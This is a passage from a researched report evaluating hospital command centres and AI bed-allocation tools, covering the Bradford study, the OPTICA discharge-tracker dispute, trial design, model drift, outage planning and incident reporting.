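| Training resumed, from May 2021 | 1.1% | 2.9% | −2.5 | −3.1 | 0.6 (−1.4 to 2.5) |

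Modelled mortality fell at both sites, and the difference between them was not statistically significant in any phase. Without the control site, Bradford could have attributed its fall in mortality to its command centre, even though mortality also fell at hospitals without one.

However, the intervals in the last column are very wide. After activation, the result is compatible with Bradford doing 1.2 percentage points better than the control site or 1.3 points worse. Since Bradford's baseline mortality was only 1.5%, this range runs from preventing most deaths to nearly doubling them. The study found no evidence that the command centre saved lives, but it could not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

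### Why the modelled fall is larger than the observed one

In the first phase, Bradford's observed mortality fell by 0.4 percentage points, from 1.5% to 1.1%, while the modelled fall was 1.4 points. The hospital admitted about 1,070 emergency patients a week, so the observed rates mean about 16 deaths a week before and 12 after. If observed mortality had fallen by 1.4 points, about one patient a week would have died.

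The two figures measure different things. The observed fall compares two averages. The model compares the rate at the start of each phase with the rate predicted for that time from the earlier trend, the time of year and the pandemic. If the actual rate in July 2018 was close to 1.1%, the predicted rate must have been about 2.5%, well above the baseline average.

That expected rate is poorly supported because the baseline lasted only 26 weeks. Half a year of data isn't enough to distinguish a rising trend in deaths from a seasonal increase, so the model has to estimate the seasonal pattern largely from later years. Any small error in the baseline trend also grows as the model projects it further ahead. The size of the modelled fall is therefore much less reliable than the finding that both sites had one.

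The pandemic makes the later phases even harder to interpret. Observed mortality at Bradford was higher after activation than at baseline, but the modelled change is a fall of 1.3 points because the adjustment for COVID accounts for the extra deaths. That adjustment starts in March 2020, only 13 weeks after activation, so the researchers had one winter quarter to observe the activated centre in normal conditions.

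### Readmissions and the effect of the technology alone

Bradford's results look better for readmissions within 72 hours, which fell from 8.2% of emergency admissions at baseline to 6.8% in the next phase and stayed near that level. Bradford's modelled change was better than the control site's by 2.1 to 5.6 points, and all four differences were statistically significant.

But most of Bradford's improvement came before the hospital had any screens. Much of the difference also comes from the control site, where readmissions rose from 2.9% to 5.6% between the second and third phases. Such a sudden rise could reflect a change in services or in how staff recorded readmissions. Mebrahtu and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites had very different trends. The third safety measure, sepsis after surgery, was available only for Bradford and did not change significantly.

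The researchers also analysed only the screens and the activation as the intervention, to separate the technology from the wider programme. Mortality was 0.5 points lower after the screens arrived and 0.3 points lower after activation, but neither change was significant. This suggests that any benefit came mainly from how people worked. The separation is imperfect because some staff said the team had moved into one room before the screens were ready, so some effects of bringing staff together may have begun before the phase to which the researchers assigned them.

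### Slower consultations and missing dates

In *The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality*, Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023) examined whether patients moved through the Bradford hospital faster. The average emergency admission lasted between 70 and 90 hours for most of 2018 and 2019. Length of stay did not change significantly in any phase. The estimated falls were about nine hours in each of the first two phases, less than two hours after activation, and half an hour after training resumed.

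Results in the emergency department were mixed. The figures below are changes from the baseline, in minutes.

| Phase | Arrival to assessment | Assessment to treatment | Treatment to end of consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient flow programme | −0.9 | +5.9 | +11.5 |
| Screens introduced | −3.0 | +4.7 | +12.3 |
| Centre activated | −9.7 | −21.0 | +53.4 |
| Training resumed | −3.1 | +10.2 | +50.2 |

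After activation, patients were assessed and treated about half an hour sooner, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation rose by 53 minutes. Adding the changes in the three steps gives a visit about 23 minutes longer. If staff had only started recording treatment earlier, the step before treatment would have shortened and the step after it lengthened by the same amount, so a change in recording could explain only part of the 53-minute rise. Infection control during the pandemic could explain some of the rest. The study had no control hospital, so it cannot show whether emergency departments elsewhere also slowed down.

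Missing data make all these times uncertain. On average, 23.4% of emergency visits had no date for when a clinician saw the patient, and 42.7% had no treatment date. The share without a treatment date fell from 67% in February 2020 to about 25% in March, then rose to more than 75% between August and December. The researchers could time a step only when staff had recorded both its start and end. If nurses skip the treatment field mainly for quick cases, for example, an increase in blanks will make the average visit look longer even if nobody waits longer.

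The share of visits without a treatment date was 21.5 percentage points higher after Bradford activated its command centre than at baseline, although Bradford had hoped the centre would improve its data. Staff in the centre knew that records could be late or incomplete, and often checked several systems and phoned the wards before acting. They were in effect the safeguard against bad data, so a hospital that bought the same screens but cut the number of coordinators would be using an arrangement that Bradford did not test.

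### Why staff liked it anyway

Staff at Bradford said the command centre had made them more confident that they were in control of the hospital. Many considered it invaluable during the pandemic, when it gained a screen for managing COVID patients. According to Johnson and colleagues, staff gave more credit to how they had adapted to the technology than to the technology itself.

The interview evidence deserves some weight, because a bed manager knows whether it has become easier to find out which wards are full, and none of the statistical measures captured that. But staff can't know how many patients would have died without the command centre, and they had no experience of managing a pandemic without one. There were also few interviews.

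Some front-line staff did not welcome it because they felt watched and feared unwanted interventions from the central team. Patients broadly supported the idea but worried that "the system" would overlook individual needs. A display that makes coordinators feel better informed can also make ward nurses less willing to report a free bed, particularly if they expect someone to overrule them about how to use it.

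The control site was also a problem. Late in the study, the researchers learned that its staff had visited Bradford and copied parts of the command centre for their own pandemic response. If the copied parts helped, the comparison would understate Bradford's benefit. Johnson and colleagues conclude that command centres are "a viable approach that should be considered", but that major improvements in safety and patient flow had yet to appear. The first conclusion is generous given the numbers. A fairer reading is that the study showed a hospital can run a command centre through a crisis, but left open whether patients benefit.

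### The dispute over OPTICA

OPTICA, the NHS discharge tracker, has no evaluation comparable to Bradford's. NHS England has mostly based its claims for the tool on before-and-after comparisons of "delay days", the extra days patients spend in hospital after they are ready to leave. OPTICA's product page reports a 14.9% fall in these days for patients who stay more than seven days. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* reports a 37% fall for long-stay patients at the hospitals run by South Tyneside and Sunderland NHS trust between February 2023 and February 2024.

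The Health Foundation, a British think tank, compared trusts that used OPTICA with trusts that did not. It used public data and a list of adopters that NHS England had supplied in confidence, and did not publish the results at first. In a letter to the statistics regulator on 22 July 2026, the Health Foundation (2026) set out three findings:

- Delay days were at very similar levels in the two groups of trusts, with no difference in the trend.
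- Trusts with OPTICA had been improving gradually before they adopted it, and continued at about the same rate.
- Performance at South Tyneside and Sunderland deteriorated markedly after adoption.

The second finding matches the example of the invented hospital, where a useless tool appeared to cut delays by 13%. The foundation found "no evidence of measurable improvements in discharge performance", but it stresses that it is not criticising OPTICA, which may help staff in other ways.

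NHS England had seen this analysis months earlier and prepared a response, which it has not published. Koopman (2026) reports the response's main results in the City AM article *NHS data counters claims*. Delay days among long-stay patients fell by 14.1–14.9% at trusts that had adopted OPTICA and rose by 2.9–3.5% at those that had not. Delay days fell by 28% for patients whom staff managed directly in OPTICA.

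The two sides counted different patients. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*, explains that the foundation included everyone, while NHS England counted only patients who had been in hospital for more than seven days, the group for whom it intends OPTICA. This is a reasonable objection, because including other patients can hide an improvement. How much it hides depends on the share of delay days that belongs to long-stay patients:

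| Long-stay patients' share of all delay days | Fall in the total if their delays fall by 14% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 11% |

Ordinary variation could easily hide a fall of 3.5%, but a comparison of many trusts should probably detect one of 11%. The share is likely to be high, because a patient who goes home on day three can add at most three delay days, while one who waits a month for a care home can add 30. NHS England could settle this by publishing the share.

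The unpublished analysis is better than a before-and-after comparison because it includes trusts without OPTICA. The gap of 17 to 18 percentage points between the groups would be impressive if confirmed. But trusts that adopt a tool early may have keener managers or more room to improve. Trusts that never adopted it have no launch date, so the analysts had to choose a date to separate "before" from "after", and a different choice could give a different result.

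The 28% figure is weaker evidence. Whether a patient is managed in OPTICA depends partly on what staff record about them, so patients in the tool may differ from those outside it. A ward that carefully enters every discharge task is probably better organised in general.

One weakness of the Health Foundation's comparison is that some hospitals that officially have the software may hardly use it. The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* cites a report in the London Review of Books that 52 of the 139 trusts "live" on the Federated Data Platform did not use any of its applications. If many of the trusts counted as adopting OPTICA did not use it, the average would understate any benefit in the trusts that did. This would help explain a null result, but it would also mean that adopting OPTICA often changes nothing.

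The contradictory accounts of South Tyneside and Sunderland may also cover different patients and months. The trust wrote the favourable case study itself, and after the regulator investigated, NHS England agreed to make this clear on its website. A case study chosen for its good result would be poor evidence whoever wrote it.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, reports that on 6 June 2026 NHS England added a warning to its methods page that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. NHS England later agreed to put a similar warning beside its main claims and to plan the release of figures for each trust. On the evidence available, a hospital should not count on OPTICA to free beds, because the published analysis finds no effect and outsiders cannot check the analysis that does find one.

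Both analyses also leave out safety. Delay days could fall because social workers arranged care sooner, or because wards sent people home before the care was ready. A hospital would need to look at readmissions and deaths after discharge to tell which had happened.

### The contract and the independent evaluation

OPTICA runs on software from Palantir, the American company that leads the Federated Data Platform's suppliers. According to Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of Parliament, the suppliers' contract began in March 2024 with an initial term of three years, and the government had until December 2026 to give notice if it wanted to leave in March 2027. Two parliamentary committees had recommended leaving.

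On 16 November the health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension instead, so the contract will now end in March 2029 (The New Arab, *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*). *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take 18 months. If it takes that long and starts after September 2027, the search will run past the end of the contract. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

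A hospital that adopts OPTICA next year should therefore expect the software it runs on to change about two years later. The hospital should ask NHS England whether OPTICA will move to the new platform, and keep its own copy of the data needed to compare the two versions. A new supplier would also mean reopening the safety case.

The independent evaluation of the platform will finish at about the same time as the platform's contract. NHS England is paying £700,000 for the three-year study, which was due to start in March 2026, with findings expected in 2029, according to Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026). Unless useful interim results appear, the government will write its requirements for the next platform without knowing whether this one worked.

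The planned evaluation will use much better methods than those behind the existing claims. Imperial College London's draft *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026) starts with OPTICA and a tool for scheduling operations. The researchers will run an interrupted time series for each trust around its own launch date, then pool the results. Using separate launch dates deals with a difficulty NHS England had raised, because trusts adopted the platform at different times. Where public data allow, they will match adopters with similar trusts that lack the tool.

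They will also check whether trusts that use a tool more improve by more, and will deliberately include places where the rollout has been slow. They will write down the outcomes, comparisons and definition of "high use" before looking at the results. Otherwise, analysts can try several definitions and report the one that gives the most favourable result, often without realising it.

The draft still has gaps. The researchers depend on NHS England for much of the data and have no baseline for use of the tools. A matched trust may be about to improve for reasons that no dataset records. The researchers acknowledge that their methods cannot prove cause and effect, and say random allocation is neither feasible nor appropriate for the platform.

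### Gains reported by American hospitals

American hospitals report larger gains than Bradford's, but they have mostly measured the gains themselves. Johns Hopkins Hospital, in Baltimore, published figures in 2021 to mark five years of its command centre. According to a summary by Mebrahtu and colleagues, patient transfers from other hospitals improved by 46%, ambulances left 43 minutes sooner, and emergency patients were allocated a bed 3.5 hours faster. The researchers note that such early reports did not come from systematic studies.

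| Where | Reported result | Who reported it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Beds allocated 3.5 hours faster, transfers up 46% | The hospital | Apparently its own past |
| University Health, San Antonio | Shorter stays | The hospital's leaders, in a webinar about their work with the software vendor | Apparently its own past |
| Saudi national command centre | Intensive-care stays 10% shorter for emergency admissions | A report on the centre | Apparently before and during the pandemic |
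| Bradford | No significant change in length of stay | University and hospital researchers | Its own earlier trend |

These results could all be true. A busy American hospital that takes patients from a whole region may have more to gain from coordination than Bradford. Johns Hopkins also reported faster transfers and bed allocation, which Mebrahtu and colleagues did not measure in Bradford, and they say they have no data to support or refute the Johns Hopkins claims. They did check intensive-care stays, which averaged 91 hours before the changes and 108 hours after, a rise of 19%. This comparison also spans the pandemic, so, like the Saudi figure, it is weak evidence about the effect of command centres.

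The measures also need careful interpretation. Allocating a bed 3.5 hours sooner helps a patient only if she reaches it sooner, and the bed may still be occupied when it is allocated. Accepting 46% more transfers helps people who need a specialist, but if the hospital has no extra beds, its own emergency patients may wait longer in the emergency department for a bed. A hospital given such figures by a vendor should ask how ward arrival times changed, what happened to patients who were not transferred, and whether the command centre opened with new staff or beds.

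### A trial that would test safety as well as speed

Random allocation is often practical for a new tool, though it may not be for a platform that most trusts already have. A health service that cannot install software everywhere at once can choose the order by drawing lots. For example, twelve hospitals could be split at random into four groups of three. After an initial three months in which no hospital has the tool, a new group would start every three months, and all twelve would have it for the last three. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

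For most of the trial, some hospitals have the tool and others do not. If a pandemic arrived in month seven, it would affect both groups, so the researchers could still compare them in the same weeks. The trial should also separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes introduced with it. All twelve hospitals could first adopt the same bed meetings, training and number of coordinators, then switch on the recommendations at different times.

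Trials should randomise hospitals rather than individual patients. If researchers randomised patients within a hospital, those scored by the tool might get beds faster only because the others waited longer. The trial would then show a benefit when the tool had merely shifted the delay to other patients.

Speed and safety each need measures that the tool cannot improve just by changing the records:

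| Measure | Why this version |
|---|---|
| Hours from the decision to admit until the patient is in a suitable bed | An allocated bed may still be occupied or unsuitable |
| The wait that 5% of patients exceed | The average can fall while a few people wait dangerously long |
| Deaths within 30 days of arrival, in or out of hospital | Earlier discharge can move a death out of the hospital's figures |
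| Emergency moves to intensive care within 24 hours of reaching a ward | These may mean that the ward could not provide enough care |
| Patients placed without the isolation or oxygen they need | Nurses can check a random sample at the bedside |
| Readmissions within seven days | They may show that patients left too soon |

For a transfer tool, researchers should follow every request, including those the receiving hospital refused. They should also break down the results by sending hospital and by whether patients needed an interpreter, since missing data can move some groups down a list. In the months before its start date, each hospital can run the tool silently, without showing its output to the staff making decisions.

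A tool meant to save time doesn't have to reduce deaths, but the trial should be able to show that it does not increase them by more than a small, agreed amount. Suppose 1.5% of patients die and the hospitals want to rule out an increase of 0.3 points or more. If the tool makes no difference, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is roughly

*n = 7.84 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²*

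where *p* is 0.015, *d* is 0.003, and 7.84 comes from the usual statistical standards. This gives about 26,000. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, which might raise the requirement fivefold, to about 260,000 in total. Twelve hospitals of Bradford's size admit that many emergency patients in about 20 weeks, so a trial lasting 15 months could be large enough, although a statistician would need to work out the exact number from the hospitals' own data.

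Before the trial starts, the hospitals should agree what they will do after each possible result. If patients reach beds an hour sooner and the trial rules out the agreed increase in deaths, the hospitals can keep the tool. If patients reach beds sooner but the trial can't rule out that increase, the trial should continue with an independent committee monitoring the results. If patients don't reach beds any sooner, the hospitals should stop paying for the tool, even if managers like it.

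A forecast of total bed demand needs a much smaller trial because it does not choose between patients. One hospital could show the forecast to bed managers in some weeks and hide it in others, in random order, for six months. Beds filled in one week affect the next, so the researchers should leave out the first two days after each change. They could then compare boarding hours in the two sets of weeks to see whether the large reductions predicted by simulations of early bed requests occur on real wards. Nobody has yet reported this comparison for the London forecast.

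## Monitoring the tool, surviving outages and reporting incidents

A tool's performance can change after its trial, as the hospital opens and closes wards, the vendor updates the software, and staff get used to the recommendations. Someone therefore has to keep measuring it for as long as the hospital uses it. The hospital should also decide before the launch which results would make it switch the tool off.

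### Launching in stages

Silent running, in which the tool makes recommendations that nobody sees, comes first because its errors cannot then hurt patients. The tool often performs worse at this stage than it did in earlier tests. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that predicted whether children with heart disease at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London would stay more than three days. The model was right 88% of the time on old records, but 78% of the time in six months of silent running, which covered 1,052 admissions. The researchers call these results consistent, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%.

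*DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models for laboratory tests at Stanford scored several percentage points lower in silent running than on old records, possibly because some data were not available live. Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report a much bigger drop for their model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants, from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The infants' ages and the image format had changed, among other things, and the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 after the researchers corrected for these changes.

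*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was happening in the clinic. That check matters a great deal for a bed tool because, if the tool suggests bed 12 and staff use bed 9, the records may never show whether bed 12 would have been suitable. Someone therefore has to phone the ward on the day about a sample of suggestions. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, although Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the research collaboration Project CANAIRI is developing some.

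A limited start on a few wards is meant to show how staff respond to the tool, which silent running cannot do. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's health, recommends using this stage to find out whether staff understand the output, why they override it and what happens when the software fails. Wards using a bed allocation tool may get better-matched patients because the badly matched ones go to other wards, so the hospital should count wrong placements across all wards.

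The limits below are invented examples.

| Stage | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, at least 8 weeks | Of 400 sampled suggestions, at least 380 suit the patient when someone phones the ward | The tool attaches one patient's data to another |
| Two wards, weekdays only, 8 weeks | Half of reviews finish within 15 minutes, and reviewers catch at least 90% of errors in practice cases | A suggestion contributes to serious harm, or two patients in a month miss the isolation they need |
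| Whole hospital | The tool passes a full review every three months | Wrong placements exceed the rate before the launch for two months running |

A stopping rule needs more than a number. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026), a review of AI in hospital administration, says each threshold needs a denominator, a time window, a data source, an owner, and someone with the authority to respond. "Stop if wrong placements are too high" has none of these. A rule that includes most of them is "The medical director suspends the tool if a nurse's monthly check of 200 placements finds more than six wrong." *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire clinical AI models in practice, so hospitals have few examples to follow.

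### What to track

| How often | Measure | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Share of beds whose information is older than the hospital's limit | A broken connection, or late entries on one ward |
| Daily | Recommendations withheld for missing fields, by field | A form that staff find hard to complete |
| Daily | Override rate and reasons, by ward and shift | Wrong bed information, or a rule that does not fit a ward |
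| Daily | Typical and longest review delay | Too many flags or too few reviewers |
| Monthly | Forecast error, including whether forecasts are too high or too low | A change in patients or services |
| Monthly | Wrong placements in a bedside sample | Poor matching rules or poor review |
| Monthly | Patients moved again within 48 hours | A first bed that was merely available |
| Monthly | Emergency moves to intensive care within 24 hours of a transfer | Patients who were too ill for the journey or the ward |
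| Monthly | Waits and wrong placements by age, sex, disability, ethnicity and need for an interpreter | Missing data that affects one group more |

The daily figures can catch a broken connection before the evening rush. The monthly figures need more patients to be reliable, and even a month may not provide enough. If a hospital receives 60 transfers a month and 3% of these patients usually deteriorate, it expects about two cases. By chance, it will see four or more in about one month in nine. Clinicians should investigate every case but judge the rate over six months or a year. Comparisons between patient groups may take even longer.

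### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose staff review 1,000 recommendations in the first month and override 100. Six months later they override 50. Either the tool has improved or staff are checking less carefully.

| | First month | Later, if the tool improved | Later, if staff check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that staff override | 60 | 30 | 30 |
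| Right ones that staff override | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong ones that staff accept | 40 | 20 | 70 |

To tell these apart, the hospital has to check the recommendations that staff accepted. In a random sample of 200, it would find about four errors if the tool had improved and about 15 if staff were checking less. Reviewing the overrides would not help, because 60% of them are justified in every column.

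The software's logs already contain some clues that take less work to collect. If staff typically took 40 seconds to accept a recommendation after opening it and now take four, they are probably not reading it. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends breaking override rates down by ward, role and seniority. If overrides have fallen only on night shifts, tiredness is a more likely explanation than better software.

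The reasons staff give for overrides can also reveal faults in the tool's data. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may reflect a known exception or a duplicate message, so it is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Twenty overrides marked "bed already taken" suggest that the bed state is out of date, and twenty marked "needs a side room" suggest that infection results are missing.

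A hospital can also measure how the tool influences bed managers' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. A bed manager could, for example, choose a bed before seeing the tool's suggestion in one case in twenty. If managers often change a good choice to a bad one after seeing it, they are trusting the tool too much.

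### When the hospital changes and the model does not

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, services or records change. The usual accuracy score, AUROC, can miss it. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on two years of emergency visits to a hospital near Perth, Western Australia, then tested it on the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but the average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4. Retraining every three or six months reduced that error to between 4.0 and 4.5.

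In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the same team compared retraining schedules at Perth Children's Hospital, which admits about 38 emergency patients a day.

| Retraining | Average error over five years, in beds a day |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 4.1 |
| Never | 7.7 |

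By 2024, the model the researchers never retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, mostly because it predicted too few admissions. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. The researchers suggest a hospital could also retrain whenever the error passes a set limit.

Both studies used past records, and a hospital should not adopt their numbers as targets. With nearly 200 visits a day, even a well-calibrated forecast would miss by about four beds on a typical day by chance alone. So the smallest errors are probably averages in which overestimates on some days cancelled out underestimates on others.

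Retraining is also slow to correct for a sudden change. Suppose a hospital turns a 28-bed surgical ward, where patients stay two days on average, into a medical ward where they stay six. A forecast based on the ward's history will predict 14 discharges a day, but fewer than five patients will leave. If developers retrain on five years of old data plus one month of new data, less than 2% of the training data will describe the new ward. They could give recent data more weight or correct the forecast by hand, but they need to know about the change before it happens. Whoever approves a change like this should have to tell the person responsible for the tool, who can then reopen the hazard log.

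Upgrades to the EHR need the same treatment. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) recommends retesting, in proportion to the risk, after any material change to the model, data or software. One quick test is to rerun a few hundred saved cases and compare the results with their correct outputs. If an upgrade renames the oxygen field and the software reads the missing field as "no oxygen needed", dozens of recommendations will change at once.

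Testing the tool on old cases won't reveal a problem with a new kind of patient. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that grade other clinical AI, and advises using a fixed set of cases and also having clinicians review fresh ones.

### When acting on a forecast makes it look wrong

Suppose a model forecasts at noon that 12 patients will be boarding at 6 p.m. Managers open eight extra beds and speed up the take-home medicines, and only three patients end up boarding. Compared with the outcome, the forecast was wrong by nine, although it helped managers prevent boarding. If developers retrain the model on many such days, it may start to predict little boarding in the same conditions, and managers would then get no warning and open no extra beds.

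*Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement, in which a crowding forecast triggers hallway beds, extra nurses and limits on transfers. The simulation assumes that staff carry out the whole plan immediately. In a real hospital they would sometimes carry out only part of it, so anyone evaluating the forecast would need a record of what staff did and when.

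The better staff prevent the event a model predicts, the worse the model appears, even if it hasn't changed. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) confirmed this in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a "victim of its own success". A hospital could therefore abandon a good tool.

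For a score that flags individual patients, Ansari and colleagues derive a correction, which in simplified form is

*share of flags that were right = share followed by the event + (events prevented ÷ number of flags)*

Suppose a tool flags 100 ward patients as likely to need intensive care. Without early treatment 60 would have needed it, but staff prevent 40 of these cases. Only 20 flagged patients go to intensive care, so the tool appears to be right 20% of the time. Adding back the 40 prevented cases gives the true figure of 60%. Nobody can observe those 40 directly, so researchers have to estimate how well the treatment works, and a poor estimate would give a misleading correction.

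The opposite problem is more dangerous because the model still looks accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get one and dies. After several such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while its use harms patients. A bed priority score could do the same if patients with a low predicted chance of survival wait longest for intensive care.

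A hospital can avoid part of the problem by forecasting something staff are less able to change. Opening a ward bed greatly affects how many patients board but has less effect on how many need admission, so forecasts of admissions are easier to check and safer to retrain. The hospital can also hide its forecast of total bed demand in some weeks, as in the trial described earlier. Hiding priority scores from the doctors of randomly chosen patients is harder to justify once staff rely on the scores, because those patients could lose help. An independent group of doctors could instead review the deaths of patients with low scores and judge whether an earlier bed might have saved them.

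### Hospital outages and the CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems for a project on ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%).

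The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 directly concerned patient care, including systems for exchanging documents when patients move between hospitals. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as systems for managing staff rotas and tracking waiting times and patient flow. A transfer tool could therefore have lost access to its data on the same morning that staff lost their usual way to send a patient's documents. In the main scan, 58% of outages with a measured duration ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

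Tully and colleagues measured all this from outside, so they could not tell whether staff had found a way to keep working. Their sample covered only users of Epic's record system, and more than half of the disrupted services were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. They did not measure harm to patients. Still, the outage stood out from normal faults, with 128 failures of connections to record systems that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

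Phones may fail too. Advisory Board (2024) reported that the outage disrupted the telephone system at an RWJBarnabas hospital in New Jersey. Cyberattacks can disrupt hospitals for much longer than a faulty update. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (2025) reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on backup procedures after a successful attack.

### Running without the tool

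When its data stop arriving, for example after five minutes without a test message, the tool should automatically replace its recommendations with a message such as "Recommendations off since 02:10. Phone the bed manager." A crashed computer cannot display that message, so the bed manager also needs to tell every ward. Staff need to recheck by phone any recommendations they have accepted but not yet acted on.

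The bed manager then phones each ward and lists its free beds on paper, noting the time of the call and whether each bed has a nurse, oxygen and a door that closes. Calling 20 wards at two minutes each takes one person 40 minutes. At the fill rate used earlier (0.5 an hour for each free bed), only 72% of the beds reported free in the first call would still be free by the end. Two callers would finish in 20 minutes and raise that to 85%. After the first round, wards should phone in every change, and only one person should allocate beds, so that two patients don't get the same bed.

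The hospital should prepare for this with printed forms and phone numbers, a few mobile phones, and runners in case no phones work. Staff may be unable to print the forms during the outage, since Tully and colleagues found that networked printers were among the services disrupted. For transfers, the referring doctor should speak to the accepting doctor and send a paper summary with the patient.

Restarting too soon can be as dangerous as the outage. When the connection returns, hours of delayed ADT messages arrive together while nurses are still entering moves from their paper notes. The tool should stay hidden until the backlog has cleared and the nurse in charge of each ward has checked its list against each bed. Staff also need to add patients who arrived during the outage and remove those who left.

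The hospital should restore forecasts last, because the gap in the data can look like several hours without admissions. Developers should exclude the gap from later training data for the same reason. After a cyberattack lasting weeks, the hospital should treat the restart as a new launch and begin with silent running.

A one-hour drill on a night shift will show whether the plan works. Observers can time how long staff take to produce a complete bed count, then walk the wards to see how many entries are wrong.

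### Where incidents go and why few are visible

Staff should report an incident to their hospital's own safety system and to the vendor. In England, hospitals also record patient-safety events in a national NHS service, and the MHRA takes reports about medical devices. In the United States, the FDA takes reports about devices, and hospitals can report confidentially to patient-safety organisations. The device-reporting rules don't cover a bed tool that is not a device, so an incident involving one may be reported only inside the hospital.

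The American non-profit ECRI has run a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. ECRI (2026) announced in August that this Problem Reporting Network now explicitly accepts suspected AI errors in clinical or operational use, including those that staff caught in time. Operational use should include bed allocation. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and publish a hazard report if they identify a safety risk. According to ECRI, no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

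ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

These figures count the people who saw errors, not how often errors occurred, so someone who saw one mistake in 10,000 outputs counts the same as someone who saw a mistake every day. The 9% represents about 11 respondents, and even in a random sample of this size the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. ECRI does not say in its announcement how it chose the respondents, who may have been more interested in AI errors than their colleagues. The tools respondents encountered most often were software that writes notes from consultations, decision support inside the EHR, and chatbots. The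 announcement has no separate figure for bed or transfer tools.

The finding that 35% were unsure may be the most useful result, because it is their job to know. Errors by bed tools are especially hard to recognise. A patient who waits four extra hours because of a bad forecast looks like any other patient on a busy day, and the nurse who reports the delay will probably choose "no bed available" from the list of causes. By the time anyone investigates, the screen has changed and the missing results have been added to the record. Hospitals could start by adding a question to their incident forms about whether software had recommended or ranked the patient's bed or transfer.

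### What an incident record must keep

Take the earlier case of the 74-year-old woman whose noon oxygen reading was not yet in her record. If the tool suggests an ordinary ward bed for her, the incident record should look something like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs the tool received | No extra oxygen; infection test negative; bed 12 free |
| Age of each input | Oxygen 4 hours 10 minutes; infection test 1 day; bed 3 minutes |
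| Output on the screen | Bed 12, "suitable", at 12:10 |
| Versions | Model, matching rules and EHR software in use that day |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted after nine seconds; did not phone the ward |
| Later corrections | Six litres a minute at noon, entered at 12:50 |
| Outcome | Emergency move to intensive care at 19:40; survived |

The software has to save its inputs when it makes a recommendation. If investigators have only the woman's final chart, they will see six litres of oxygen recorded at noon and may conclude that the tool ignored it or the reviewer was careless. The saved inputs show that neither had the reading. The nine seconds still matter, because a call to the ward would probably have revealed the problem.

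Hospitals should keep the same record for near misses, which are more common and easier for staff to discuss. One case like the woman's might lead only to a reminder to enter oxygen readings on time. But if eight of ten near misses involve oxygen readings more than three hours old, the hospital has good reason to shorten the time limit for that field or connect the monitors directly to the patient record.
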